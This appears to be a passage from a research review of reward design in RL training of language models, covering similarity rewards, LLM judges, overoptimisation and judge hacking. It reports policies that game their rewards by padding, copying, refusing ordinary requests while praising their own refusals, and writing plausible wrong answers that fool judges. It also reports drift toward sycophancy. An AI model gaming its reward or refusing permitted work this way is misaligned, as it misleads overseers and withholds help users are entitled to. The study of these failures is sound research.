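GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed most about the effect of training with the reward model, which raised the 3B policy's grade from GPT-4 by 0.40 but lowered its human rating by 0.66. By step 60, the policy was already writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. Raters found its answers too long and incomplete, probably because many broke off at the limit.

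Later training runs often include an explicit penalty for length. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty proportional to the length of the final answer, used because the reward model preferred longer responses. In *Read Before You Use* (2026), the penalty depends on how long the answer is relative to the reference. An answer loses nothing until it is twice as long as the reference, and the penalty then rises linearly to 0.5 at four times the reference's length. If the reference has 100 words, an answer of 300 words loses 0.25. This prevents the policy from padding every answer, but it relies on the references being about as long as a good answer should be.

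PrefBERT's advantage in human ratings is less certain. Its overall rating is given as 3.36, but its ratings for the three collections are 3.5, 3.55 and 3.6. An average can't be lower than every number in it, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Weighting the three collections equally would give PrefBERT 3.55 and the untrained policy 3.27. The sample may also be smaller than the 150 prompts the study describes, because several of its percentages, such as 37.80% and 13.41%, are possible with 82 ratings but not with 150. If individual ratings vary by about one point, the difference between two averages of 82 ratings has a margin of error of about 0.3. With that margin, the ratings show that people disliked the reward model's long answers, but not that they preferred PrefBERT's answers to the untrained policy's.

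The trained policies also differed in how they answered. When raters preferred the PrefBERT-trained policy to the untrained one, they often did so because it followed instructions such as "explain in two sentences" or wrote more fluently. They also found its structured answers easier to read. The policies trained with BERTScore and ROUGE-L tended to give generic answers. When asked to sort a list of AI technologies into categories, they often defined each technology instead. The ROUGE-L policy also repeated word pairs nearly twice as often as it had before training.

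Li and colleagues suggest that ROUGE-L and BERTScore varied too little to provide a strong training signal. But a narrow range is not in itself a problem for GRPO, so a more likely explanation is that the small differences reflected wording rather than quality.

### Why the two studies disagree

A policy rewarded for resembling its references can only become as good as they are. In the study by Li and colleagues, supervised training on the references lowered the 3B policy's grade from 3.59 to 2.59, so imitating them more closely made the answers worse. The researchers point to the casual and sometimes incorrect Reddit posts used as references. The 1.5B policy's results fit this explanation, since training with BERTScore lowered its grade by 1.27 on the Reddit questions but by only about 0.4 on each of the other collections. The Italian policies were trained to imitate explanations by professional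 tutors, which were probably much better references.

PrefBERT used the same poor references as BERTScore, yet training on its scores improved both policies according to GPT-4. PrefBERT had been trained on ratings that people or models gave to answers when a reference was available, so it could give a high score to an answer that differed from the reference in useful ways. Embedding similarity can't learn to do this because any difference from the reference lowers the score.

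Even a good reference is only one of several good answers. *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about stories, with two correct reference answers for each question. The average cosine similarity between the two references was 0.54, lower than the 0.62 between the system's answers and the references. A policy rewarded for similarity to one reference could therefore lose reward by giving the other. Using the higher of the two similarities as the reward would reduce this problem, but somebody has to write the second answer.

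The studies also measured similarity differently. Pappone and colleagues embedded each explanation as a whole and subtracted its similarity to the average explanation, which removes some of the reward for generic text. BERTScore has no such adjustment for individual answers. Pappone and colleagues also gave their policy a full point for choosing the right option, whereas the policies trained with BERTScore were rewarded only for similarity. For grading, one study used language models to compare pairs of explanations, and the other used GPT-4 to assign a grade.

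No experiment varies all of these factors one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed. The Italian study does isolate the similarity measure. When it replaced the adjusted cosine with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, and kept the references and the other three reward terms the same, Elo fell by 47 points. How a reward measures similarity therefore seems to matter even when the references are good.

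*Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) got better results from a judge than from a similarity measure. It trained a small model, Phi-3-mini, to answer medical exam questions, with a reward based either on a judge's score or on how many medical concepts the answer shared with the reference. Both versions also included a small reward for consistency. Averaged over three runs each, exact-match accuracy was 0.667 with the judge and 0.592 with concept overlap. Combining the judge and overlap rewards raised accuracy by about three points over the judge alone, but with 500 test questions this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

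Concept overlap is different from embedding similarity, and it also had a weakness. Early in training, when the policy wrote incoherent text, the program found no medical concepts in it, so all the answers in a group scored zero and the scores couldn't show which was better. Still, exact match is a more independent test than another model's score, and the exact-match result is evidence that a judge can be the better reward when the answer has to be factually right.

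### Similarity rewards for a language with little data

Similarity is also attractive for languages in which judges may be unreliable. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3 4B to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. They began with supervised training on 5,000 examples, then used GRPO with groups of eight. Their encoder was trained on pairs of Tibetan and Chinese sentences with the same meaning.

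The reward was zero if an output's cosine similarity s to the reference was at or below a threshold τ, and (s − τ)/(1 − τ) if it was higher. With a threshold of 0.6, a similarity of 0.8 would give a reward of 0.5. If all eight outputs are above the threshold, the formula doesn't change their order. It mainly affects bad outputs, which all get zero, so the policy doesn't learn from meaningless differences between them.

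A multilingual encoder can give a high score to a sentence that mixes Tibetan and Chinese, because its meaning may still be right. The researchers added a reward of 1 for output in a single script and 0 for output in mixed scripts. Without this reward, the policy often mixed the two languages.

A translation experiment compared four reward combinations. Similarity with the script check gave an average cosine of 0.716 with the references, compared with 0.638 for BLEU with the script check. But the first policy was trained to increase the same kind of measure, so its higher score is weak evidence that it translates better. The other results are also hard to interpret. Combining BLEU, similarity and the script check gave 0.618, lower than the score without similarity. Removing the script check from that combination gave 0.231, well below the policy's 0.559 before GRPO. If the encoder had simply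 been rewarding mixed-language text, the score should have stayed high, so that run may have failed for another reason.

The comparison with supervised training is more useful. Here the supervised policy trained on all the data, and GPT-5.2 chose between the two policies' outputs.

| Measure | Supervised training | GRPO with similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: similarity to the reference | 0.828 | 0.716 |
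| Translation: BLEU | 0.601 | 0.452 |
| Translation: preferred by GPT-5.2 | 59.2% | 33.5% |
| Headlines: similarity to the reference | 0.650 | 0.640 |
| Headlines: ROUGE-L | 0.310 | 0.253 |
| Headlines: preferred by GPT-5.2 | 35.1% | 51.2% |

Supervised training did better on translation by every measure, including the one GRPO was optimising. For headlines, GPT-5.2 preferred the GRPO policy's output, although it shared fewer words with the references. The difference makes sense because a news story can have many good headlines, while a translation has to stay close to the source. Similarity rewards may therefore be most useful when an answer can take many forms but the reference still conveys the right content.

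Zhang, Liu and colleagues also argue that the similarity reward protects what the model already knows. After translation training, the GRPO policy scored 47.0 on a test of Chinese reading comprehension and the supervised policy scored 41.8. But supervised training used a learning rate 40 times as high as GRPO's and ran for three epochs (passes through the data) instead of one. The supervised policy may have forgotten more only because its parameters changed more. Separating the two explanations would require a supervised run with smaller updates.

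### Rewards for staying close to a source

Many systems retrieve passages and ask a model to answer from them. A common reward for training these models is faithfulness, the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, found that models trained with this reward learn to copy from the passages.

A copied sentence is nearly always supported, whereas a sentence that the policy writes itself is more likely to contain a mistake. In one dataset with human labels, the passages failed to support 12.2% of the sentences that models had written themselves and 1.9% of those they had copied. If ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, and the support rates are s_c for copied sentences and s_w for written ones, then:

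faithfulness = s_w + ρ(s_c − s_w)

Suppose the passages support 80% of the sentences the policy writes itself and 95% of the sentences it copies. Raising the copied share from 40% to 80% increases faithfulness from 0.86 to 0.92, even though the sentences the policy writes itself are no more reliable than before.

The researchers trained Qwen 3.5 9B on this reward, using a small checking model to decide whether the passages supported each sentence. They also tried penalties for drifting from the original model and for copying. The results on one set of questions were:

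| Training | Faithfulness | Words copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a drift penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The policy trained with plain GRPO nearly maximised the reward by giving very short answers, most of them copied. Each penalty prevented one shortcut but left others available. With the drift penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but the policy refused more than twice as many questions. With the copying penalty, it refused most questions and wrote more empty sentences, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

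GRPO itself contributes to the problem because it gives every sentence the advantage of the whole answer. In the researchers' samples, it would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied sentences and 75.5% of the supported sentences that the model wrote itself, counting only sentences whose probability it would change. The researchers instead calculate a separate advantage for each sentence. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it itself, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it.

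Across four models and five sets of questions, this method reduced the error rate of the policies' own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. Two LLM judges rated the resulting answers about as good overall as the original models' answers, and did not prefer any of the other trained policies to the original models.

Other rewards that compare output with expected content can also encourage a policy to skip work. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), customer-support agents trained on a score for the accuracy and coverage of their answers almost stopped consulting the knowledge base. The researchers added a reward of 0.2 × p × q, where p is the answer's precision and q is the share of relevant sections the agent retrieved. An agent that retrieves everything but makes unsupported claims gets little reward from this term, because p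 is low. The change increased retrieval of relevant sections and modestly reduced unsupported claims.

### Grading with a judge like the reward

When the grader shares a bias with the reward, training strengthens the bias and the grader scores this as an improvement. GPT-4's high grades for the reward model's 710-word answers are probably an example, and the human ratings exposed it. Measuring the Tibetan policies by cosine similarity is a more direct example, since the reward and the test were nearly the same. All the graders in the Italian study were language models, so any such bias should have helped the judge-trained policy. This makes the similarity-trained policy's lead harder to dismiss.

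A common precaution is to evaluate the model with a held-out judge, one that was not used in training. *MEMENTO* (2026), which trains models to take notes on long documents, used Qwen 3 14B as the training judge and a 235B Qwen model for evaluation, so that exploiting the training judge would not inflate the reported accuracy. However, both judges are Qwen models and may accept some of the same wrong answers.

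*Read Before You Use* used OpenAI's 20B open model as the judge in training and GPT-6 Luna as the judge in evaluation. The two judges agreed on 85.7% of 300 answers, with a kappa of 0.70. This is reassuring about the training judge's quality, but high agreement can also mean that the held-out judge shares the training judge's errors. Suppose the training judge wrongly accepts 100 of a trained policy's 1,000 answers. If the held-out judge accepts 80 of those 100, these errors alone inflate the measured accuracy by eight percentage points, compared with one point if it accepts 10. The useful figure is therefore the share of the training judge's false acceptances that the held-out judge also accepts, measured on answers from the trained policy.

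Pham and colleagues were more careful than most. Their main evaluator came from a different model family than the checker that supplied the reward, and human annotators confirmed that the error rate had fallen. *Beam Model Technical Report* compares its automatic evaluation directly with human preferences. An in-house arena predicted that the trained model would beat a competitor, GLM 5.2, in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred it in 56.3%. Most projects can afford a check like this, since measuring a win rate near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 384 independent human comparisons.

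## What a policy takes over from its judge

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, ran 814 GRPO training runs to test whether a policy trained on a judge's verdicts learns which answers are right or learns the judge's habits. The policies learned very little about which answers to new questions were right, even from a much stronger judge. But when a judge had rejected correct answers to one kind of question, the policy often refused to answer new questions of that kind. Other studies find that a judge can also change the length and tone of a policy's answers.

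### Rewarding "I don't know"

Yue and Vance trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short factual questions from memory or reply "I don't know". Each run used 750 training questions from TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open, three collections of trivia and search questions, and about 750 others for testing. The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, and 0.5 for "I don't know". If the judge makes no mistakes, answering therefore earns a higher average reward than "I don't know" only when the policy is right more than half the time.

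The main judges were open models of 8B to 13B parameters that saw no reference answer. Each gave a probability that the answer was correct, and the training program accepted the answer if this exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the Qwen 3.5 9B judge accepted 87% of Llama's correct answers on PopQA, but also 49% of its wrong ones. If these rates held for every question, a policy that is right with probability q would earn on average:

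0.87q + 0.49(1 − q) = 0.49 + 0.38q

This exceeds 0.5 once q is above about 3%, so guessing nearly always gets a higher reward than admitting ignorance. Llama did learn to answer almost every question. It gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when it was trained with rewards from an answer key.

The researchers made the judges stricter by raising the threshold for accepting an answer. At the strictest setting, where a judge accepted about 35% of the untrained policy's answers, the Qwen judge accepted only 2% of Llama's wrong answers. But 83% of Llama's answers were correct, and the judge accepted only 37% of Llama's answers overall. Any judge that accepts so few, even one with access to every correct answer, must reject at least 55% of the correct ones (1 − 0.37/0.83). For example, the Qwen judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the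 answer a 0.96 probability of being correct and the threshold was 0.98.

Raising the credit for "I don't know" didn't solve the problem. Yue and Vance raised it to 0.85 and turned off GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can cancel out a higher credit. They left the judges at their usual threshold. The Qwen policy trained with the Qwen judge still abstained less than half as often as the one trained with the answer key, and it gave twice as many wrong answers.

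### Verdicts on single answers

When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the policy mostly learned to give that answer to that question alone. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

In a cleaner test, the grader accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a function of the question and answer. By the end of training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36%, as expected by chance. The policy had memorised which wrong answers earned reward, but this did not help it on other questions.

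Correct verdicts did not carry over much better. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a rule applied to the untrained one. The rule samples 32 answers to each question and abstains on the questions where the fewest samples agree, abstaining as often as the trained policy does. On a scale where answering everything correctly scores 100, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule. Those trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained with a reference-based judge scored 1.0 above, but neither lead was distinguishable from zero.

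Training corrected some answers but spoiled others. The table shows the changes per 100 new questions. The last row is for a reward that contains no outside knowledge, so it shows how much training alone changes answers.

| Source of the reward | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain relative to the last row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
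| Reference-based judge | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Agreement with the policy's own samples | 0.8 | 1.1 | – |

A far stronger judge added only about one correct answer per 100 new questions, because a reward just raises or lowers the probability of answers the policy already samples. If the policy never produces the right name, the judge has nothing to reward, and learning who directed one film does little to help the policy name the director of another. The policy can, however, apply its own confidence to new questions. Training taught it to do in a single answer roughly what it could already do by comparing 32 samples, which reduces the computation needed per question.

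The result depends on the training method. Yue and Vance penalised drift from the original model and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of all the parameters. With the penalty, 8% to 17% of the answers to new questions changed. Without it, 22% to 94% changed, and in two Llama runs with a lenient judge, accuracy fell by about half. Training that changes a model more could transfer more of the judge's knowledge to it, or damage it more.

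### Verdicts on a kind of question

The PopQA training set included 17 questions about the capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training, but the Qwen judge rejected 11 of those 12 at its strictest setting. The researchers tested the trained policy on 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones. Llama had known 187 of the former capitals before training, but afterward it refused to give 98% of them, including those of the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. It refused only 1% of the present-day capitals it knew.

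To check whether the twelve verdicts had caused this, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections into a fixed grader and changed only those twelve by hand. One version copied the Mistral judge at its strictest setting. The other copied the Qwen judge at a moderate setting, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did. These are the shares of known former capitals that the trained policies refused:

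| Correct answers rejected, of 12 | Llama, strict grader | Qwen, strict grader | Llama, moderate grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% | 5% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% | – |
| 8 | 91% | 81% | – |
| 12 | 97% | 76% | 90% |

Each figure averages only two or three runs, and the 31% is the average of one run at 9% and another at 54%. But in every column, each run where the judge rejected all twelve answers refused more questions about capitals than any run where it rejected none. So twelve verdicts in a training set of 750 questions can determine whether a policy answers a whole category of questions.

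The policies also treated former and present-day states more differently than their judges did. The strict OLMo judge would have rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy it trained refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. The reward partly explains this. If the policy treats former capitals as one kind of question, answering gets an average reward of about 0.16, less than the 0.5 for "I don't know", so refusing them all gives a higher reward. For present-day capitals, answering gets 0.54, so answering them all gives a higher reward. The reward can't be the whole explanation, because Llama refused 85% of questions about former capitals when the strict grader had rejected only four of the twelve.

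An error carries over if it follows something that the policy can recognise in a new question or in its own answer. Yue and Vance measured this by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions:

| What the grader did | Effect on new questions relative to training questions |
|---|---|
| Accepted an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Rejected correct answers to an arbitrary half of each type of question | 0.04 |
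| Accepted wrong answers that other judges tended to reject | 0.09 |
| Rejected correct answers as a strict judge did | 0.17 to 0.27 |
| Accepted long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejected most correct answers to certain types of question | 0.77 to 0.87 |

The strict judges also rejected many correct answers to questions asking which country a place is in. On a fresh set of PopQA questions, Llama policies trained with these judges refused 83% of the country questions that Llama had reliably answered before training. Policies trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

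All of these are short factual questions, so the effect on longer answers is uncertain. Yue and Vance looked for a similar pattern in open-ended requests. They found that the judges' rejections of harmless answers were not concentrated in particular categories, so they did not train a policy on them.

### Why averages and juries missed the loss

The lost category did not show up in accuracy or abstention rates, because the judges changed which questions the policies refused but not how many. At the strictest setting, out of every 100 new questions, policies trained with the judges refused 25.5 that they had known how to answer. Policies trained with random rejections refused 26.6 such questions at the same overall abstention rate.

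The Llama policy still knew most of the former capitals it had refused to name. When the researchers prevented it from writing "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of them. Policies that learn to refuse more generally can lose more of their ability to answer. The answer key for NQ-open listed too few acceptable wordings and rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers. Four of six Qwen runs trained with it replied "I don't know" to every new question. When forced to answer, those policies were right on 4% of questions, compared with 26% before training.

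Combining the judges into a jury didn't prevent the loss of former capitals. When one judge rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five equally strict judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, depending on the policy. The policies trained on that vote refused to answer for 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former capitals they knew. The jury was better than any of its members at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.90 for the two policies' answers, but voting didn't remove the error that led to the refusals because the members shared it.

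Better-informed judges did prevent the loss. Policies trained with Sonnet, or with the reference-based Qwen judge at its usual threshold, refused no questions about former capitals in this test. But the reference-based judge also caused refusals when the researchers made it accept only 35% of answers, so a reference doesn't prevent refusals if the threshold is too strict.

A developer can look for such losses before training by collecting the answers on which nearly all the untrained policy's samples agree and counting how many the judge rejects in each category. This needs no labels, but the collected answers include some that are consistently wrong. The count predicted Llama's refusals fairly well at the strictest setting, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across ten categories, but the correlation was only 0.14 at the moderate setting, so refusals by category are also worth checking after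 training. Even at the moderate setting, Llama refused 42% of questions about former capitals with the Qwen judge and 38% with the Mistral judge, while abstaining on only about a quarter of all new questions.

### Rewarding agreement with the policy's own samples

If a judge's knowledge hardly carries over, a policy may not need a judge to learn when to abstain. Yue and Vance tested a reward based only on the untrained policy's own answers:

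1. Before training, the policy answers each training question 32 times.
2. If at least 20 of the answers agree, that answer becomes the key for the question, whether or not it is right.
3. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earns a reward.

This takes 24,000 short answers, generated once, and needs no labels. A judge has to grade up to 30,720 answers in every run.

Across six combinations of policy and dataset, the method scored on average 0.2 points below training with the answer key. This comparison is too favourable because NQ-open's answer key is faulty. Without that dataset, the average shortfall across the remaining four combinations is 1.2 points. The method also led to far fewer refusals on the former capitals than the strict Qwen judge did. Qwen refused 9% rather than 82%, and Llama refused 11% rather than 98%.

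The method works badly when a model is consistently wrong. On TriviaQA, Qwen's answers were right half the time only when 29 of the 32 samples agreed, so requiring 20 rewarded many confident mistakes. The policy abstained too rarely and scored 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 fixed this, but choosing the number takes some labelled questions. Even with 100 of them, most estimates of the agreement level at which Qwen was right half the time fell between 15 and 31. Setting the requirement too high brings back the problem of models refusing questions they can answer. When all 32 answers had to agree, Qwen refused to answer for 24% of the former capitals it knew, and Llama for 59%.

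Better graders still gave better results. Policies trained with Sonnet scored on average 2.0 points higher than those trained on their own samples, and policies trained with the reference-based judge scored 3.1 points higher. Applying the method to explanations would also require a similarity score or another judge to decide which answers agree.

### Length, tone and flattery

A policy can use the same style on any question, so a reward for style carries over easily. When Yue and Vance's grader accepted most wrong answers of five words or more, the policies wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This carryover can help or harm. With the OLMo judge, Llama began to answer NQ-open questions in full sentences. Of the questions it answered and had previously got wrong, it now got about a third right, compared with 12% with the answer key. Sonnet decided which of these answers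 were right, and the researchers thought it was generous in a few of the cases they read.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) trained Qwen 3 4B with the same health rubric under five different judges, and its answers became much longer under several of them. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, answers averaged 2,930 characters and scored 0.296. Using LoRA instead of training all the parameters reduced the average to 1,058 characters and the score only to 0.295, so the extra length had added almost nothing to measured quality. An explicit length penalty also kept answers short without lowering the score. Yue and Vance used LoRA throughout, so training all the parameters might have changed their policies' answers more.

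*Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may accept overlong wrong answers and so encourage a policy to write them, but it does not compare judges to test this.

A reward can also make a policy sound more certain. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model trained on its own judgments of moral arguments went from weighing competing duties to giving verdicts. Its use of words such as "must" and "should" rose by about one standard deviation, and roughly a quarter of that rise remained after adjusting for answer length. Of the style features significantly associated with the reward, 82% changed in the rewarded direction. Bullet points became more common even though the reward slightly disfavoured them, so not every change in style came directly from the reward. The study did not train with a different judge, so it can't show whether one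 would have produced a different tone.

The evidence on flattery is also indirect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that five reward models all favoured agreement with users' wrong answers to some extent, but it didn't train any policies on them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that a reward's bias towards agreement predicts which way the policy's behaviour drifts during training.

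A small tilt can have a large effect. In the standard theory of training with a penalty for drift, the best policy multiplies the original odds of answer A over answer B by:

e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose agreeing with a user's mistake earns 0.2 more than correcting it, and β is 0.1. The odds of agreeing then rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Actual training may stop well before this optimum.

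Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the judge's preference. They instructed one copy of the judge to love being harsh and another to love being gentle, and also compared rude with polite judges and persuasive with neutral ones. The policies, which had 1B and 1.7B parameters, wrote only lists of invented words or numbers. The reward was the probability that the judge model assigned to each list, rather than a grade.

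After 80 training steps, the judge's preference had reliably affected how the policy described its own manner in six of twelve combinations of trait, policy and type of list. The policy moved towards the judge's preference in four of these and away from it in two. The effects were small, shifting the policy's implied choices between two descriptions of itself by at most about one percentage point.

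In these runs, the judge was the same model as the policy. In related experiments with preferences for animals, Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of another model family, or from larger 8B judges. Using a different model as the judge may therefore reduce this subtle influence, but it doesn't prevent the loss of whole categories, because strict judges from four families all made Llama refuse most former capitals.

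### Judges that reason before scoring

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges that reason before scoring with judges that only score. OpenAI's 120B open model served as the gold-standard judge and rated answers from 0 to 9. Qwen 3 judges of 1.7B to 14B parameters were trained on about 164,000 of these ratings, and most of the reasoning judges also learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning. The trained judges then supplied rewards for three policies of 4B to 8B parameters, in GRPO runs of up to 1,200 steps.

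Nearly all the policies eventually earned close to the maximum score from their own training judges. The table shows how well some of these judges agreed with the gold-standard judge on fixed answers, and how the gold-standard judge's scores for the policies changed during training. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that penalizes small disagreements less than large ones, and 100 is perfect agreement.

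| Training judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Gold-standard judge's scores for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | Rise, then fall |
| 4B, reasoning with imitation | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning with imitation | 89.3 | Keep rising |

The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold-standard judge slightly less than the 14B score-only judge did, yet its policies ended with much higher scores. Using a larger score-only judge delayed the fall in scores but didn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues trained 8B judges that reasoned for about 43, 200 and 982 tokens on average. The judge with the longest reasoning gave the best results, and policies trained with the shortest reasoning lost more of their gains than those trained with the medium length.

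This seems to conflict with *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, in which verdict-only judges often trained better policies. But that study used a different training method, and its judges didn't learn from the gold-standard judge's own reasoning, which seems to have mattered most here. Without such imitation, the reasoning judges here did no better than the score-only ones. Imitation probably made the training judges more like the gold-standard judge, so answers that scored well with one also scored well with the other.

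The Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge earned high scores from the gold-standard judge, but when the researchers read 100 of its outputs, they found that it consistently refused ordinary requests and then praised its own refusals.

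## How a policy exploits a judge's mistakes

A policy can learn to write answers that a judge overrates, for example by refusing ordinary requests and praising itself for refusing. Its reward can then keep rising after quality has stopped improving. Researchers call it overoptimisation when further training raises the reward but makes the answers worse. How severe this is depends on which mistakes the judge makes and how often the policy writes answers that trigger them.

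### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a 6B reward model stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train smaller reward models, which supplied the reward. During training, the small model's scores kept rising, while the large model's scores for the same policy rose and then fell along a curve:

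R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values. The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at a distance of about 4.5, with a score of 1.8. Lowering β to 0.3 moves the peak to a distance of about 10.3 and raises the score there to 3.1. In the experiments, larger reward models had a lower β and about the same α, so a policy could train on them for longer and gain more. A 6B policy did not overoptimise noticeably more than a 1.2B one. Penalising drift had about the same effect as stopping earlier.

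More training data for the reward model also helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons increases the gain by only about 12%.

In both studies, the reward came from a model trained on preferences, and optimizing for that reward improved the policy at first but later made it worse. Optimizing for a prompted judge's scores may not improve the policy at all.

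### A judge that accepts plausible mistakes

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* trained Qwen 2.5 policies of 0.5B and 1.5B parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The judges saw the problem and the policy's solution but no reference answer. The reward was based on how strongly a judge favoured "yes" over "no" when asked whether the final answer was correct. The study covered 12 pairs of policy and judge, with two to four runs each.

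The judges accepted a larger share of answers to held-out problems after training in all 11 pairs where the study recorded this, but average accuracy on 200 held-out problems did not rise by more than 0.04 in any pair, about one standard error. As a control, the study repeated the training with a reward for correct answers and tested the policies on 500 problems. Accuracy rose by 0.054 for the 1.5B policy (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096) and by 0.022 for the 0.5B policy, a gain that could be chance. The judges therefore seem to have prevented the larger policy from improving, but the smaller policy might not have improved with any reward.

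To measure how far a policy exploited its judge, the study set a pass mark at which the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training. It then calculated a fooled fraction from the judge's false-positive rate (FPR):

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR₀ is the rate before training, so h is 0 if the rate hasn't changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. With the 1.5B policy, the Qwen 7B judge's rate rose from 22% to 54%, which gives (0.54 − 0.22) / 0.78, or about 0.41. These are the results for the 0.5B policy, which solved 33% of the held-out problems before training:

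| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Fooled fraction | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 0.989 | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 0.975 | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 0.834 | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 0.816 | 25% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 0.853 | 21% |
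| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 0.673 | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 0.374 | 33% |

Across both policies, the fooled fraction was about 0.97 with the Qwen 1.5B judge and 0.4 with the 7B judge. The weakest judges also made performance worse. At step 150, the 0.5B policy still solved 32% of the problems when trained with the correct-answer reward, but only 2% when trained with the OLMo 1B judge.

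A weak judge fails quickly because it accepts many wrong answers early in training. Each training step used 64 answers. Early on, about 22% of the 0.5B policy's answers were correct, so each step had about 14 right answers and 50 wrong ones. At the pass mark, a judge accepts about 11 of the right answers. The Qwen 1.5B judge also accepts about 22 of the wrong ones, so two thirds of the answers it accepts are wrong. The 7B judge accepts about 8 of the wrong ones. The policy passed a fooled fraction of 0.3 after about 14 steps with the 1.5B judge and 49 with the 7B judge.

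The author and a language model read 220 of the policies' answers that the judge had accepted but an automatic checker had marked wrong. In 127, the solution was fluent but the plan was wrong, for example because it left out a step. Another 54 had an arithmetic slip, and 28 misread the problem. The policies did not use strange or padded text to get these answers accepted. In most pairs, the accepted answers were shorter than the wrong answers that the judge rejected, so a length penalty would not have removed them.

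Accuracy during training was also misleading. With the Qwen 3B judge, the accuracy of the 0.5B policy's training answers rose from 24% to 39%. After 50 steps, accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 13 percentage points for randomly sampled answers, but by only 0.4 points when the policy always chose its most probable next token. The samples had mostly become more like the answer the policy already favoured. This also happened early in training with the correct-answer reward, so the rise in sampled accuracy isn't a sign of hacking, though it can be mistaken for learning.

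Judges with a higher AUC before training tended to be fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between AUC and the fooled fraction over the 12 pairs. Within each model family, the larger judge was also fooled less. But the three judges of 7B to 8B had fooled fractions from 0.37 to 0.85, so size is a poor guide across families. AUC doesn't explain all the differences either, since Llama 8B and Qwen 3B had almost the same AUC on the 0.5B policy's answers but fooled fractions of 0.67 and 0.82.

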